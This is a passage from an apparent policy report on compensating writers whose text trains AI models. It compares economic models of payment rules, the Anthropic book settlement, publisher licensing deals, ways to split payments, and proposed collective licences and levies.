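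Registration would deal with works whose owners nobody can find. Peukert cites estimates that these make up about 13% of European books still under copyright and as much as 95% of early twentieth-century newspapers, and that clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the pages. With a register, a developer could treat any unlisted work as free to use. Most forum users would never register, which does little harm if the purpose is to encourage writing, since they weren't writing for money. Registration is harder to defend as fair, because big publishers would register everything, while a blogger with a few hundred readers might not know the register existed.

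The Berne Convention's limits on registration are another obstacle, though a register of refusals is less demanding. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), the European Parliament passed a resolution in March 2026 asking the EU's Intellectual Property Office to manage opt-outs. It also asked for a rule that courts presume infringement when an AI company doesn't make the required disclosures about its training data. This presumption would help contributors who can't prove that a developer used their text.

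Lawmakers could avoid some of copyright's constraints by creating a separate right. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training that would add to copyright holders' existing rights. They think it is appropriate because AI can process far more text than people can, faster and more cheaply. Contributors would no longer depend on how judges apply fair use, and the new right need not last as long as copyright. Recordings already have their own minimum term, which Pollock's 2007 draft gives as 50 years from publication, compared with the songwriter's life plus 50 years for the song.

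Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to produce fair revenue sharing once a learnright exists, since AI can learn from many sources. Farboodi and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, because each source can charge less when developers have more sources to choose from. An individual learnright might work for a newspaper with an unusual archive, but most contributors would probably have a right to license something that nobody needs to buy from them. The right would also go to copyright holders, so a staff reporter would usually get nothing.

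Pasquale and colleagues, however, ask whether the people whose work trained AI will share in the value it creates. Pollock's formula can't answer this question of fairness, because it treats money that moves from the public to creators as neither a gain nor a loss. Someone who thinks contributors deserve a share even if paying them doesn't lead to more writing has no reason to limit that share to new text or to 15 years.

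None of these claims would limit what a site can charge for access. Sag argues that Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI are mostly about reliable access, because Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue over them. If the claims were short, Reddit could still charge for posts from 2011 after their writers were no longer owed anything, as long as developers couldn't get the text elsewhere.

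### When should the clock start?

The simplest option is to start the claim at publication. If the term is short, developers then pay for new text but not for the accumulated stock, without any further rule. Under a five-year claim, a company that trained a model in 2035 would owe money for text published since 2030 and nothing for older text.

Proving when a text was published would be difficult. Web pages often carry no date or the wrong one, and crawlers collect many copies of the same text at different times. The law could date a text by its earliest copy in a public web archive, which would also stop a site from renewing its claim by reposting an old article. An encyclopedia entry that people edit every week would need a separate term for each addition, so that a minor correction didn't restart the claim on the whole entry.

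The term of a claim could start when a developer first trains on a text, since that is when the writer first has something to claim, but she usually can't find out when that happened, or whether it did. An essay from 1995 that a developer first used in 2030 would carry a 15-year claim until 2045, which would bring back payment for the stock. Developers could also start the term early on purpose. A company might train a small, cheap model on its entire collection, wait for the claims to expire, and then train the model it wanted to sell.

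Restarting the term with each new model would make the claim permanent in practice, since the leading companies release several models a year. Contributors might reply that each model is a new use and deserves a new payment, but reprinting a novel doesn't restart its copyright. At Pollock's default numbers, a permanent claim gives the writer 22% more than a 15-year claim but increases the public's loss from reduced access by 85%.

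A company can also keep selling a model after the claims on its training text expire. If a claim ends in 2030, for example, the company might still be selling a model that it trained on the text in 2029. A fee due at the time of training avoids any dispute over those later sales, because the developer pays for every text whose claim is still in force that day and owes nothing afterward. A royalty on the model's sales would need a rule for when payments stop, though the sums would usually be small because companies replace their models quickly.

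## Which payment rule do economic models favour?

A five-year claim pays a contributor a very different sum if she bargains with developers than if a regulator sets the fee. Several economists have built models to compare such rules, but the models reach different conclusions, mainly because they start from different assumptions about how much people write when nobody pays them for training and how much competition AI developers face.

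Peukert makes the fullest comparison, covering four rules in his analysis for the European Parliament. Under a free exception, developers may train on everything and pay nothing. Under an exception with opt-out, they may train on anything whose owner hasn't objected. Under opt-in, they need each owner's agreement, and the two sides bargain over the price. Under a statutory licence, they may train on everything but must pay a royalty, which a public authority sets as a percentage of their revenue.

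### How Peukert's model works

In the model, the value of AI to its users depends on how much text developers can train on and how fresh that text is:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A | What the keenest user would pay for AI | About $404 |
| D | The stock of existing text | The same number as A |
| σ | Share of the stock that developers may use | 1 under a free exception or a statutory licence |
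| γ | How much gaps in the stock hurt | 2.88 |
| μ | New text as a share of what it takes to replace the value that old text loses, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.786 without payment |
| m | How much freshness matters | 0.5 |

If developers lose 2% of the stock, σ is 0.98, and 0.98 to the power of 2.88 is 0.943, so AI loses almost 6% of its value. The loss is larger than 2% because the works that owners withdraw differ from the rest, which leaves gaps in what the AI knows. AI also loses value when the stock is less fresh. At Peukert's decay rate of 1.5% a month, writers have to add 1.5% to the stock each month to keep μ at 1. If they add 21% less, AI loses 11% of its value.

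A royalty raises the price of AI, so some users leave. A collecting society takes a tenth of the royalty for administration, and the rest pays creators for new work. People would still make 79% of the new work without payment, so the royalty only has to pay for the other 21%.

The best royalty is the smallest one that brings μ back to 1. A lower royalty lets the text go stale, which gives every user a worse product, while a higher one makes AI cost more and the collecting society take more without improving AI. Peukert shows that the harm from setting the royalty slightly too high grows with the square of the error, so it starts out tiny, while the harm from setting it slightly too low grows in direct proportion to the error. He therefore advises regulators to err a little on the high side.

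### Yearly gains under each rule

To put dollar figures on the four rules, Peukert used an estimate of what AI is worth to its users. It came from an experiment in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis offered Americans real money to give up AI. By varying the offer, they worked out how many people valued AI at each amount. They found that AI is worth $97 billion a year to Americans beyond what they pay for it, the figure mentioned in the previous section. This could be too high, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, or too low, because AI has improved a great deal since the experiment.

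The table shows the results in billions of dollars a year. Figures with "about" are calculated here from Peukert's formulas.

| Rule | Total | AI users | AI developers | Creators, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 |
| Opt-in, equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 |
| Free exception | 79.8 | about 78 | about 1.9 | 0 |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | about 72 | about 1.8 | 0 |
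| Opt-in, creators set the terms | 63.6 | 25.0 | about 0.6 | 43.0 |

The free exception produces a smaller total gain than the statutory licence because people write less and the training text goes stale. If nobody wrote less, the free exception would be the best rule, with a gain of about $102 billion. A 21% fall in new work lowers the AI's quality, A, by 11%. This cuts the total gain by 21%, because a worse AI has fewer users and is worth less to each of them. The opt-out does even worse, since some works are withdrawn from training and nobody is paid to make new ones.

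Creators gain almost nothing from the statutory licence after covering the cost of the extra work. Peukert intends this, because paying them more would transfer money from AI users without producing any new writing. But creators would be $32 billion a year better off bargaining for themselves, so they have a strong reason to oppose the rule he recommends.

Developers earn more under the licence than under the free exception because their users pay the royalty and the product is better. Any single developer would still prefer that only its rivals paid, which is a good argument for making the licence compulsory.

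The totals appear to subtract the cost of administration twice. In the opt-in market with equal bargaining power, this cost is $3.8 billion. Since it is 10% of royalties, the royalties must be $38 billion. Subtracting administration and the $2.2 billion cost of new works leaves about $32 billion, which is the creators' figure in the table. The total of $84.6 billion then subtracts the $3.8 billion again. Counting it once gives about $88 billion for this market and $99 billion for the statutory licence. The rules keep the same ranking, but the gap between these two narrows from $14 billion to $11 billion.

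### What the ranking depends on

The statutory royalty that Peukert calls "modest" comes to about half of AI revenue. Developers keep $2.3 billion and pay out $2.4 billion, including the collecting society's share. The royalty does little harm in the model because AI is so cheap. If the keenest user would pay $100, the price is $1.20 without the royalty and $2.40 with it, and only about 1% of users leave. The price is this low because Peukert puts developers' American revenue at $2.25 billion a year. With the $7 billion that Brynjolfsson and Collis report for the industry, the royalty would need to be only about a quarter of revenue.

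The royalty is also this low only if the money goes to work that people would not otherwise have made. A collecting society can't tell which blog posts would not have been written without payment. Paying for all new work at the same rate would take almost five times as much money and raise the royalty to about 84% of AI revenue. The total gain would hardly change, since most of the extra money would move from AI users to people who would have written anyway. But users and developers would be much less likely to accept the higher royalty.

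Opt-in comes second because of its price. Equal bargaining power produces a royalty of about 97% of AI revenue, which drives away a quarter of users. Peukert instead attributes opt-in's weakness to the cost of finding rightsholders and to patchy coverage, but his figures fit his formulas only if nearly every work is available. If just 2% of works stayed out at that royalty, opt-in would do worse than the free exception. It is a large assumption that payment would persuade almost everyone to take part, because the only evidence on participation comes from an image collection in which about 7 in 10,000 rightsholders opted in without being offered money.

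The weakest input is the cost of new work. Peukert uses an estimate that producing a song cost $1.14 in 2011, which he adjusts to $1.64 for inflation. It is hard to believe that anything could be recorded for that amount. He then multiplies it by a number of missing works derived from D, which has no natural unit. He sets D to 404, the same number as the keenest user's valuation in dollars. Multiplying 404 by 1.5%, 21.4% and $1.64 gives 2.1, which accounts for nearly all of his $2.2 billion. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to pay enough writers. If the true cost were above about $18 billion a year, eight times his figure, the free exception would do better than the statutory licence.

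AI quality also depends on new work, but the ranking of payment rules stays the same across a wide range of assumptions about how much. Peukert chose 0.5 as a reasonable value for this dependence, m, without measuring it. The free exception ranks first only if m is below about 0.06, meaning that a 21% fall in new work makes AI less than 1.5% worse. But the model counts the whole loss immediately. If text loses 1.5% of its value a month and the flow of new text drops by a fifth, half of the eventual shortfall in the stock takes nearly four years to appear.

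The 21% comes from Peukert's study of Unsplash photographers. People write forum answers for reasons other than money, so payment of any size may bring back very few of them. Peukert accepts that where creators respond weakly to payment, free exceptions or subsidies may be better than royalties. He also finds that the best royalty falls towards zero if administration is expensive or developers face little competition.

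Peukert says the numbers are "not policy advice" and provides a public simulator where anyone can change them. He still cites the $14 billion advantage to support his recommendation of a statutory licence. The model gives good reason to think that a small payment for new work can benefit AI users, but its estimate of the size of that benefit is close to a guess.

### Paying for harm afterwards

A statutory licence pays creators whether or not AI has hurt them. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, instead favours letting developers train on everything and making them compensate creators who turn out to lose money. He assumes that developers use too many works to negotiate over them in advance. When a model needs only a few sources, developers can negotiate, and an earlier version of the paper (Gans, 2024) found that copyright then does better than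 no copyright.

In the 2024 draft of the paper, each creator decides how much to invest in the quality of her work, and a developer decides how much to invest in its AI. Better works make a good AI cheaper to train. But the AI sometimes gives its users the creator's work without payment, and nobody knows how often until the AI is on sale. If a user has a 20% chance of getting the work this way, the creator's best price and her profit both fall by 20%. A creator who expects this invests 20% less in quality.

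Full copyright prevents that loss but denies the developer the text. Without copyright, the developer gets the text, but creators invest less. Which is better depends on whether the text saves more in training costs than creators lose in sales. If the developer instead pays for harm afterwards, it trains on everything and pays lost profits to any creator whose loss exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is close to zero, creators invest almost as if AI did not exist, but it can be that low only if the developer can afford all the claims.

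The rule would pay nothing to most people who write on the web. Someone who answers questions on a forum has no profits to lose, so she could never claim. A newspaper could claim if it showed that readers had cancelled subscriptions because a chatbot gave them its articles.

Gans developed the proposal in an essay, "Permission to Learn", published on 28 October 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, the essay defines lost profits as what a creator would have earned if the AI had never existed, minus what she actually earns. Taken literally, this definition would cover a romance novelist who loses sales to AI-generated romances, even if none of them copies her. The payment could be far larger than in the 2024 draft, where the only harm comes from the AI giving people the creator's own work. The proposal would also stop courts from awarding statutory damages, which don't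 require proof of loss, for copies made in training.

Brinsa's main objection is that someone has to prove the loss. In the model, everyone can see each creator's harm as soon as the AI is on sale. In reality, a novelist who has lost $5,000 might need a $20,000 expert to show that AI was the cause, so she would not bring the claim. If developers know this, they have less reason to stop their models from reproducing books. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". A collective claim by thousands of novelists would spread the cost, but it would still be hard to show how much each had lost.

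Creators could also lose their claim over training without getting compensation in return. Gans acknowledges that the compensation would need a new law, but he has submitted a brief supporting fair use in the New York litigation against OpenAI. If the court rules that training is fair use and Congress doesn't then pass that law, creators would keep only their existing right to sue over outputs that copy their work.

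### When text becomes scarce

Yang and Zhang argue that the right rule can change over time. In each of their model's two periods, the most skilled creators make their own work, less skilled ones use AI, and the least skilled make nothing. The regulator decides how much the AI company must pay for human work and how much copyright protection AI-generated work receives.

If an AI company already has plenty of text, letting it train for free is best for everyone, including creators, because the AI improves and the creators who use it earn more. Once the existing text has run out or gone out of date, the company can improve its AI only with new human work. Free training then discourages people from producing that work, so it can slow AI development as well as hurt creators. In this case, a government that cares mainly about AI progress should require more payment than one that cares mainly about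 consumers.

Yang and Zhang put large language models in the second case because developers have already trained on most of the available text. This classification is debatable, because developers can reuse old text, much of which keeps its value for years. Scarcity seems to describe news and recent facts better than text in general.

When text is scarce, the better payment rule also depends on how strongly copyright protects AI output. Strong protection encourages creators to switch from writing to prompting, which reduces the supply of human work. Free training then makes the shortage worse. If protection is weak, free training can still be the better rule. American courts and the Copyright Office have refused to protect AI-generated work, while Chinese courts have protected some AI images whose makers refined their prompts. On this model, free training would therefore be easier to defend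 in the United States than in China.

### When one company has the power

Peukert assumes that AI companies compete hard for users, as do Yang and Zhang. Farboodi and colleagues look at the supply side, where a single AI company buys work from many creators. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and she decides how hard to work. If the company can train on her work for free, she makes no effort, because the economic model includes no other reason for her to write.

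Even when the company has to pay, it pays too little. It pays one price for all of a creator's effort, so to get a little more from her it must pay more for everything she does. Extra effort therefore costs the company twice what it costs her, and a highly original creator makes about half the effort that would be best for society. In a large market of creators with similar work, each makes about 79% of the best effort, because the first part of their effort is worth much more to the company than the rest and it cuts back less.

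Farboodi and colleagues add a long-run problem they call the "curse of precision". As an AI gets better, people rely on it more when they write, so their work becomes more alike. The next model trains on that work and gets worse, even though people keep supplying new text. If this is right, Peukert's royalty could restore the number of new posts but not their variety.

The intermediary they propose would collect a lump sum from the AI company and pay each creator according to what her work adds, partly based on her effort and partly as a fixed subsidy. They assume that the intermediary knows how hard each creator works and has no interests of its own, and they do not present the proposal as a finished policy.

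The stock photograph site that Luo and colleagues model also has power over its customers. Requiring it to pay for training can leave the weaker of its two creators with no sales, as the previous section explained. The table applies Luo and colleagues' formulas to the numbers from their charts, in a market of 1,000 customers.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 349 | 75 |
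| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers who buy AI images | 602 | 925 |
| Price of a human image | $0.35 | $0.63 |
| Price of an AI image | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Stronger creator's income | $37 | $90 |
| Weaker creator's income | $5 | $76 |
| Site's profit | $429 | $389 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they pay | $62 | $3 |

Payment raises the two creators' combined income from $42 to $167 but cuts their sales by four-fifths. The site loses $40, so it would not choose to pay with these numbers. Customers lose nearly all their previous gains, because the site charges AI users the full amount an AI image is worth to them and raises the price of human work. The total across creators, the site and customers still rises by about 5%, since more customers get an image that matches their taste exactly.

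The result depends on AI being easy to direct. If customers must work hard at their prompts, the weaker creator keeps some sales. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, assumes instead that people who use AI get a random item from whatever it tends to produce. AI then floods popular subjects and neglects niche ones. He shows that a site can draw out more human work by paying some creators extra, without detecting which posts came from AI. That would be useful to a forum whose owners fear paying for pasted chatbot answers, but the assumption fails there because people can ask a chatbot for exactly the niche that pays best.

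### The case for weaker protection

Other economists worry more that payment would hold back AI. In a 2024 working paper for Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, Bertin Martens argued for less copyright protection for both the inputs and outputs of generative AI. In his view, making developers license their training text leads to worse models and less competition, which slows economic growth.

In *The Battle for Data*, a Lisbon Council policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that easier access to text always means less money for its owners, so countries have to decide how much growth to give up to pay creators. He thinks an unrestricted copyright exception would raise GDP the most, but he defends the European opt-out as a compromise. He adds that creators would keep their rights over AI outputs that copy their work.

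Peukert ranks the same opt-out last. The gains in Biga's model come from giving developers more text to use, while most of the loss in Peukert's model comes from people writing less. If they don't write less, the free exception is best under Peukert's formulas too, as it is in Biga.

The evidence on growth is limited. Peukert reports that research output, patents and new companies grow about 0.5% faster in countries whose copyright law allows automated analysis of text. He treats the difference as a correlation, and countries that pass such laws may also be friendlier to technology in other ways.

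### Why the models disagree

| Model | What creators do if training is free | Who has market power | Rule that does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert | Make 21% less | Almost nobody | Statutory licence with the smallest royalty that works |
| Gans | Invest less if AI gives away their work | The AI company, over users | Compensation after proven harm |
| Yang and Zhang | Write less, which matters once text is scarce | Nobody | Free training at first, payment later |
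| Farboodi and colleagues | Make no effort | The AI company, over creators | Collective bargaining |
| Luo and colleagues | Leave the site if sales don't cover their costs | The site, over customers and creators | Payment for the highest total, no payment for customers |

Some of these models describe different businesses, so they can all be right. Chatbots have close rivals and free versions, as in the market Peukert describes. A photograph site that trains its own image generator is closer to Luo and colleagues' model. The same royalty could cost that site's customers a good deal while barely affecting chatbot users.

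The disagreement about how much people would write unpaid is harder to settle. Almost any payment would be worth its cost if free training stopped people from writing altogether, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model, but no payment would be if free training had no effect on writing. Forum users and novelists probably fall near opposite ends of that range, yet each model assumes that all creators respond alike or that their responses vary only with skill or originality.

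These models also can't show how long a claim should last. In Peukert's model, creators receive the money as they make the work, so no claim continues into later years. The AI company in Farboodi and colleagues' model also pays for creators' effort when they make it. Yang and Zhang's model has two periods, but they don't say whether a period is a year or a generation. In Gans's model, creators would collect for as long as they could prove losses, which is a few years for most books and the whole copyright term for a small number.

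## How much would contributors receive, and through whom?

Contributors who have received money so far got it through a lawsuit or a private contract, not through any of the rules economists have modelled. The largest sum was the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle the part of *Bartz v. Anthropic* that concerned its library of pirated books.

### What $1.5 billion comes to per book

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the sums.

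| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three authors who sued | $45,000 |
| Left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
| Books claimed | 440,490 |
| Payment per book | $3,127.28 |

The judge awarded the lawyers 6.8% of the fund instead of the 12.5% they had asked for, which added about $195 to the payment for each book. The rest of the fund is divided among the owners who file claims, so fewer claims mean larger payments. Owners claimed 91% of the 482,460 eligible books. If they had claimed only 10%, which would be normal for a class action, each claimed book would have earned more than $28,000.

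The first payments, about 70% of the total, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a first instalment of $2,203.56 per book. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund.

Most authors with a publisher split the payment equally with it, which is the default while the publishing contract is in force. Authors who have recovered their rights or published the book themselves keep the full payment. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has 14,087 titles in the settlement and stands to collect about $21 million.

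The settlement covers only books with a registered American copyright, though Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, many of them duplicates. Publishers were often responsible for registration. Writer Beware quotes an author who will receive nothing for three books because their first publisher failed to register them. The same publisher takes half of the payment for two of the author's other books.

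Anthropic paid the $3,127 per book because of how it got the books, not for training on them. Fortune (2026), however, describes the money as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic says neither of the two pirate collections was in the training text of any model it has sold. It must destroy the files, and it gets no right to use the books in future. Authors can still sue over what its models write.

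The $3,127 per book is about four times $750, the usual minimum in statutory damages for infringing a work under American law. It therefore reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial much more than what a novel adds to a model. In his 2025 ruling in the case, Judge Alsup held that a developer may buy a printed book, scan it and train on the scan. While that ruling stands, a developer can buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars instead of paying $3,127.

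### What developers pay for licences

Companies that own large, well-defined collections have sold licences directly. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* lists deals between OpenAI and the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Times* of London, the *Financial Times*, *Time*, *Le Monde* and the German publisher Axel Springer. *The New York Times* also negotiated with OpenAI and sued when the talks broke down.

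The companies rarely publish prices, but three deals from 2024 give some idea. News Corp, which owns the first two newspapers on that list, reportedly stood to receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. HarperCollins, a book publisher that News Corp also owns, offered some authors a deal to license their older non-fiction to a technology company for three years at $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year.

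These prices cover more than training. A news deal usually lets a chatbot show and link to current articles, and any licence protects the developer from a lawsuit. The HarperCollins offer is the closest to a pure training price. It would give the author about $830 a year, which would matter to many writers. The offer went to authors of existing books, who, by the stock-and-flow argument, needed no incentive to write them.

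Reddit had roughly 73 million daily users when it signed its $60 million deal with Google. An equal share would have been about 80 cents each, but the company kept the money. Luo and colleagues note that Reddit and Meta both make training rights a condition of using their sites, so anyone who posts there has already given them away. Many people who write product reviews or comment on news articles have done the same. These people make up most of the web's contributors, and licensing deals exclude them.

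Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, is an exception. When it licenses collections of images for training, it puts part of the revenue into a Contributor Fund and shares that among the photographers, broadly in proportion to how many of their images it sold. This works because Shutterstock already has each photographer's name and bank details and a record of every image, whereas a forum has only a username and an email address for each contributor.

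A site can also charge crawlers. In 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system in which a crawler must pay the site's price to get a page. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes a related standard, Real Simple Licensing, which lets publishers attach machine-readable terms to their pages. A collective organisation negotiates and collects royalties for the publishers that join.

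A site's income depends on its number of pages, which favours big sites. If the price were a tenth of a cent a page, a forum with two million pages would earn $2,000 each time a developer crawled all of it, and a blogger with 300 posts would earn 30 cents. A crawler that ignores robots.txt and disguises itself pays nothing unless the site can detect it.

ProMarket (2025) objects that private deals will concentrate the AI industry because only a few large companies can afford the best archives. This seems right for newspapers and scientific publishers, and it is one of the main arguments for replacing private deals with a single tariff that any developer can pay.

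### Twenty-two dollars each

Suppose a government set such a tariff and sent everyone a share. In Peukert's calibration, creators receive about $2.2 billion a year under the statutory licence, the rule he ranks first. Split equally among 100 million contributors, that would be $22 each a year.

Nobody has counted the contributors, and each one's payment would be inversely proportional to their number. A billion people would get $2.20 each. If only five million people who write for a living qualified, they would get $440 each.

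The $22 also depends on a very high royalty, about half of AI revenue in Peukert's figures. A 5% levy on the $7 billion he cites as industry revenue would raise $350 million, or $3.15 per contributor after a tenth goes to administration. Paying $22 each at that rate would take about $49 billion in revenue. The industry has grown a great deal since his estimate, so that much revenue is not far-fetched, but a 5% levy would still be large.

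Peukert allows $243 million a year for administration, or $2.43 for each of 100 million people. With that, the collecting body would have to confirm who each person is, link them to their text, settle disputes and pay them. The Anthropic settlement set aside $18.2 million for a similar job, or about $41 for each book claimed. At $41 per person, administration would cost $4.1 billion, nearly twice the amount the scheme had to distribute.

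The comparison is a little unfair, because the settlement is a one-off that required tracing owners through old contracts, while a permanent scheme would spread its set-up costs over many years. But owners of books are easier to trace than owners of most web text, which has no title, registration number or publisher with the author's address.

### Dividing by words, readers or effect

Equal shares would give a novelist and someone who wrote a single product review the same $22. The table below shows how other rules would split the $2.2 billion. It divides the 100 million contributors into three groups, and all the figures for these groups are assumptions, used only for illustration.

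- 94 million casual posters write 1,000 words a year, and their posts get 100 readings.
- 5 million regulars, such as specialist bloggers and people who answer most of a forum's questions, write 50,000 words and get 5,000 readings.
- 1 million professionals write 200,000 words and get 200,000 readings.

The last column shows payments based on how much each group's text affects the model. These figures assume that nine-tenths of casual posters' text and half of professionals' text repeats what other people have written, and that all of the regulars' text is new to the model.

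| | Equal shares | By words | By readings | By effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual poster | $22 | $4.04 | $0.94 | $0.61 |
| Regular | $22 | $202 | $47 | $306 |
| Professional | $22 | $809 | $1,877 | $612 |

Casual posters would lose most of the $22 under any rule other than equal shares. Under the last two rules they would get less than a dollar, which is less than it would cost to send the payment. A sensible scheme would therefore skip payments below a set minimum, and 94 million people would receive nothing.

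Paying by the word is the easiest rule to apply, but also the easiest to cheat. At these rates contributors would receive about 0.4 cents a word, so someone who posted a million words of chatbot output would collect about $4,000. The retired plumber who needed more than a dollar to keep answering questions would earn about 60 cents for a 150-word answer.

Readings are harder to fake, although people already buy fake clicks for advertising fraud. Hugh Stephens reports that the US Copyright Office's economists have suggested a similar rule that uses a work's revenue as a rough proxy for its value. This is a reasonable proxy for books and newspapers, but it would pay forum users nothing, since their posts earn no revenue of their own.

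The last two rules differ most for regulars, who get over six times as much if the scheme pays by effect. The assumption behind this fits Jia and Nagaraj's finding that Books3 helped models most with less popular books. Someone who documents old boilers for a few hundred readers may be worth more to a developer than a columnist with a large audience.

Luo and colleagues compare two such rules in their model of a stock photograph site. In the example from the previous section, the site shares AI revenue equally, and the stronger creator earns $90 and the weaker one $76. If the site instead pays in proportion to how much each creator's images improve the AI, their formulas give $111 and $55. Customers pay the same prices and the site makes the same profit, so the choice only moves money from one creator to the other. But when the weaker creator's images add very little to the AI, her proportional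 share may not cover her costs.

### How would anyone measure a text's effect?

The test described earlier, training a model with and without a text, can't measure a single blogger's contribution. Two training runs on identical text give slightly different models because each starts from different random values, and that difference would be far larger than the effect of one blog.

Leaving out one text at a time also undervalues all of them. The two plumbing forums described earlier would get credit for only $20 of the $110 they are worth together.

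The Shapley value, a method from game theory, corrects this. It is the average amount a contributor adds when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Each forum joins first in half of the orders, when it adds $100, and second in the other half, when it adds $10. Its share is therefore $55, and the two shares sum to the full $110. However, the calculation requires the value of every combination of contributors, and each combination needs its own training run. With thirty contributors, there are more than a billion combinations.

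Influence methods estimate how a passage affects a model's answers without retraining the model. Researchers can calculate how training on the passage would change the model's parameters, and which change would make a particular answer more likely. If the two changes point in the same direction, the passage gets credit for the answer. A fuller version also accounts for how the rest of the training text would counteract the passage's effect on the parameters, but researchers can only approximate this for a model with billions of parameters. The result estimates the effect of giving the passage slightly more or less weight in training, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it altogether.

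A method that needs less computation is to search for the training passages that most resemble an answer. But a passage can resemble an answer without having influenced it. If 400 sites carry the same instructions for bleeding a radiator, all 400 resemble the answer equally, so this method gives the original author no stronger claim to payment than the last person to copy the instructions.

All of these methods are hard to apply to the whole web, because crediting a single answer means checking billions of passages. Developers also clean, merge and rewrite text before training, which can break the link to its writer. There is no agreed measure of what a model should be good at, and payments based on a test of mathematics problems would go to different people than payments based on a test about films. Sag rejects licensing at web scale because of practical problems like these.

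He is probably right about individuals, but measuring groups looks feasible. A regulator could sort text into about 50 categories, such as local news, medical research and home repair, and have developers train small models with different categories missing. The results would give a rough division of the money between categories. Within each category, a collecting body could divide the money by readings or revenue, or give it to the sites. But small models may miss effects that appear in large ones, as they did in Jia and Nagaraj's test.

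### Collective licences

Music already has bodies that license millions of songs together and share out the fees. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that such bodies are uniquely equipped to do the same for AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body that would gain from this, published their paper.

So far, most collective licences for text do not cover AI training. Hugh Stephens lists the Copyright Clearance Center's licence, which covers AI systems that companies use internally, and similar licences in Australia and Britain that exclude the training of generative models. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has since been working on a licence that would cover such training, according to The Express Tribune.

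In a 2025 talk, *Generative AI*, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubts that the approach can work. She says that outside music, America has almost no collecting societies. The bodies that offer licences probably don't hold the rights they would need, because old publishing contracts didn't mention training and leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher owns those rights. These bodies also lack the text itself, which is why developers go straight to publishers. Even with a well-designed scheme, she expects that "transaction costs would likely swamp payouts".

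The $41 per book in the Anthropic settlement gives her last point some support if the payouts are $22, but much less if they are $3,127. Collective licensing therefore looks feasible for books, journals and newspapers, which have known owners and are worth enough to cover the paperwork. It looks hopeless for forum posts unless the money goes to the forum.

She also worries about competition, because a compulsory licence could suit the largest developers, which have already trained on the web for free and can afford a fee that keeps newcomers out. Unlike a fixed fee, a percentage of revenue would mostly avoid this problem, since a company with no sales would owe nothing.

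The Dutch language model GPT-NL shows the weakness of paying contributors a percentage of revenue. Its developers put half of their licence revenue into a common pool, which they divide according to use among the publishers and others who supplied text. But Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* points out that the model doesn't yet seem able to compete, in which case the suppliers will receive almost nothing.

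Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues in an October 2026 paper that even a successful licence may not get money to writers. Rijo (2026) explains in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that supporters of payment in Europe often describe it as a human right of creators. The UN covenant behind that right protects the interests of a work's author, but licence fees go to the copyright owner, which is frequently a publisher, record label or film studio.

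Izyumenko also finds weaknesses in two remedies: a general levy on AI companies to fund culture, and a right for authors to receive a small payment even after selling their copyright. Her point applies even more strongly to the web, because a novelist can bargain with the next publisher for a better split, while a Reddit user gets the same terms as everyone else.

The Anthropic settlement handled this problem better than most contracts would have. The author's half of the $3,127 is a larger share than authors normally get from book sales. But a court-approved plan set the equal split, and a private licence has no such plan unless the author's contract includes one.

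### Levies and bills

Several governments and organisations have proposed rules that would apply to every developer. The most detailed proposal is *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) from Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge. It would have companies pay a percentage of what they earn in the EU from selling access to models trained on public web content. In return, rightsholders would lose the right to opt out of training. The scheme would exclude paywalled content and retrieval, so newspapers could still charge for both.

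To address the problem Izyumenko raises, Open Future proposes a right to payment that creators cannot sign away, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A further fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and projects such as Wikipedia.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, made a simpler proposal earlier in 2026. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, he wants all commercial providers in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, to pay a share of their revenue into a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Developers would gain protection from lawsuits over training on publicly available online material. Mistral has an interest in that protection, and it would pay far less than its American rivals because its revenue is much smaller.

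In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory payment linked to revenue. The money would go through collecting bodies to registered rightsholders. Bot Populi criticises the plan for ignoring Wikipedia and the rest of the information commons.

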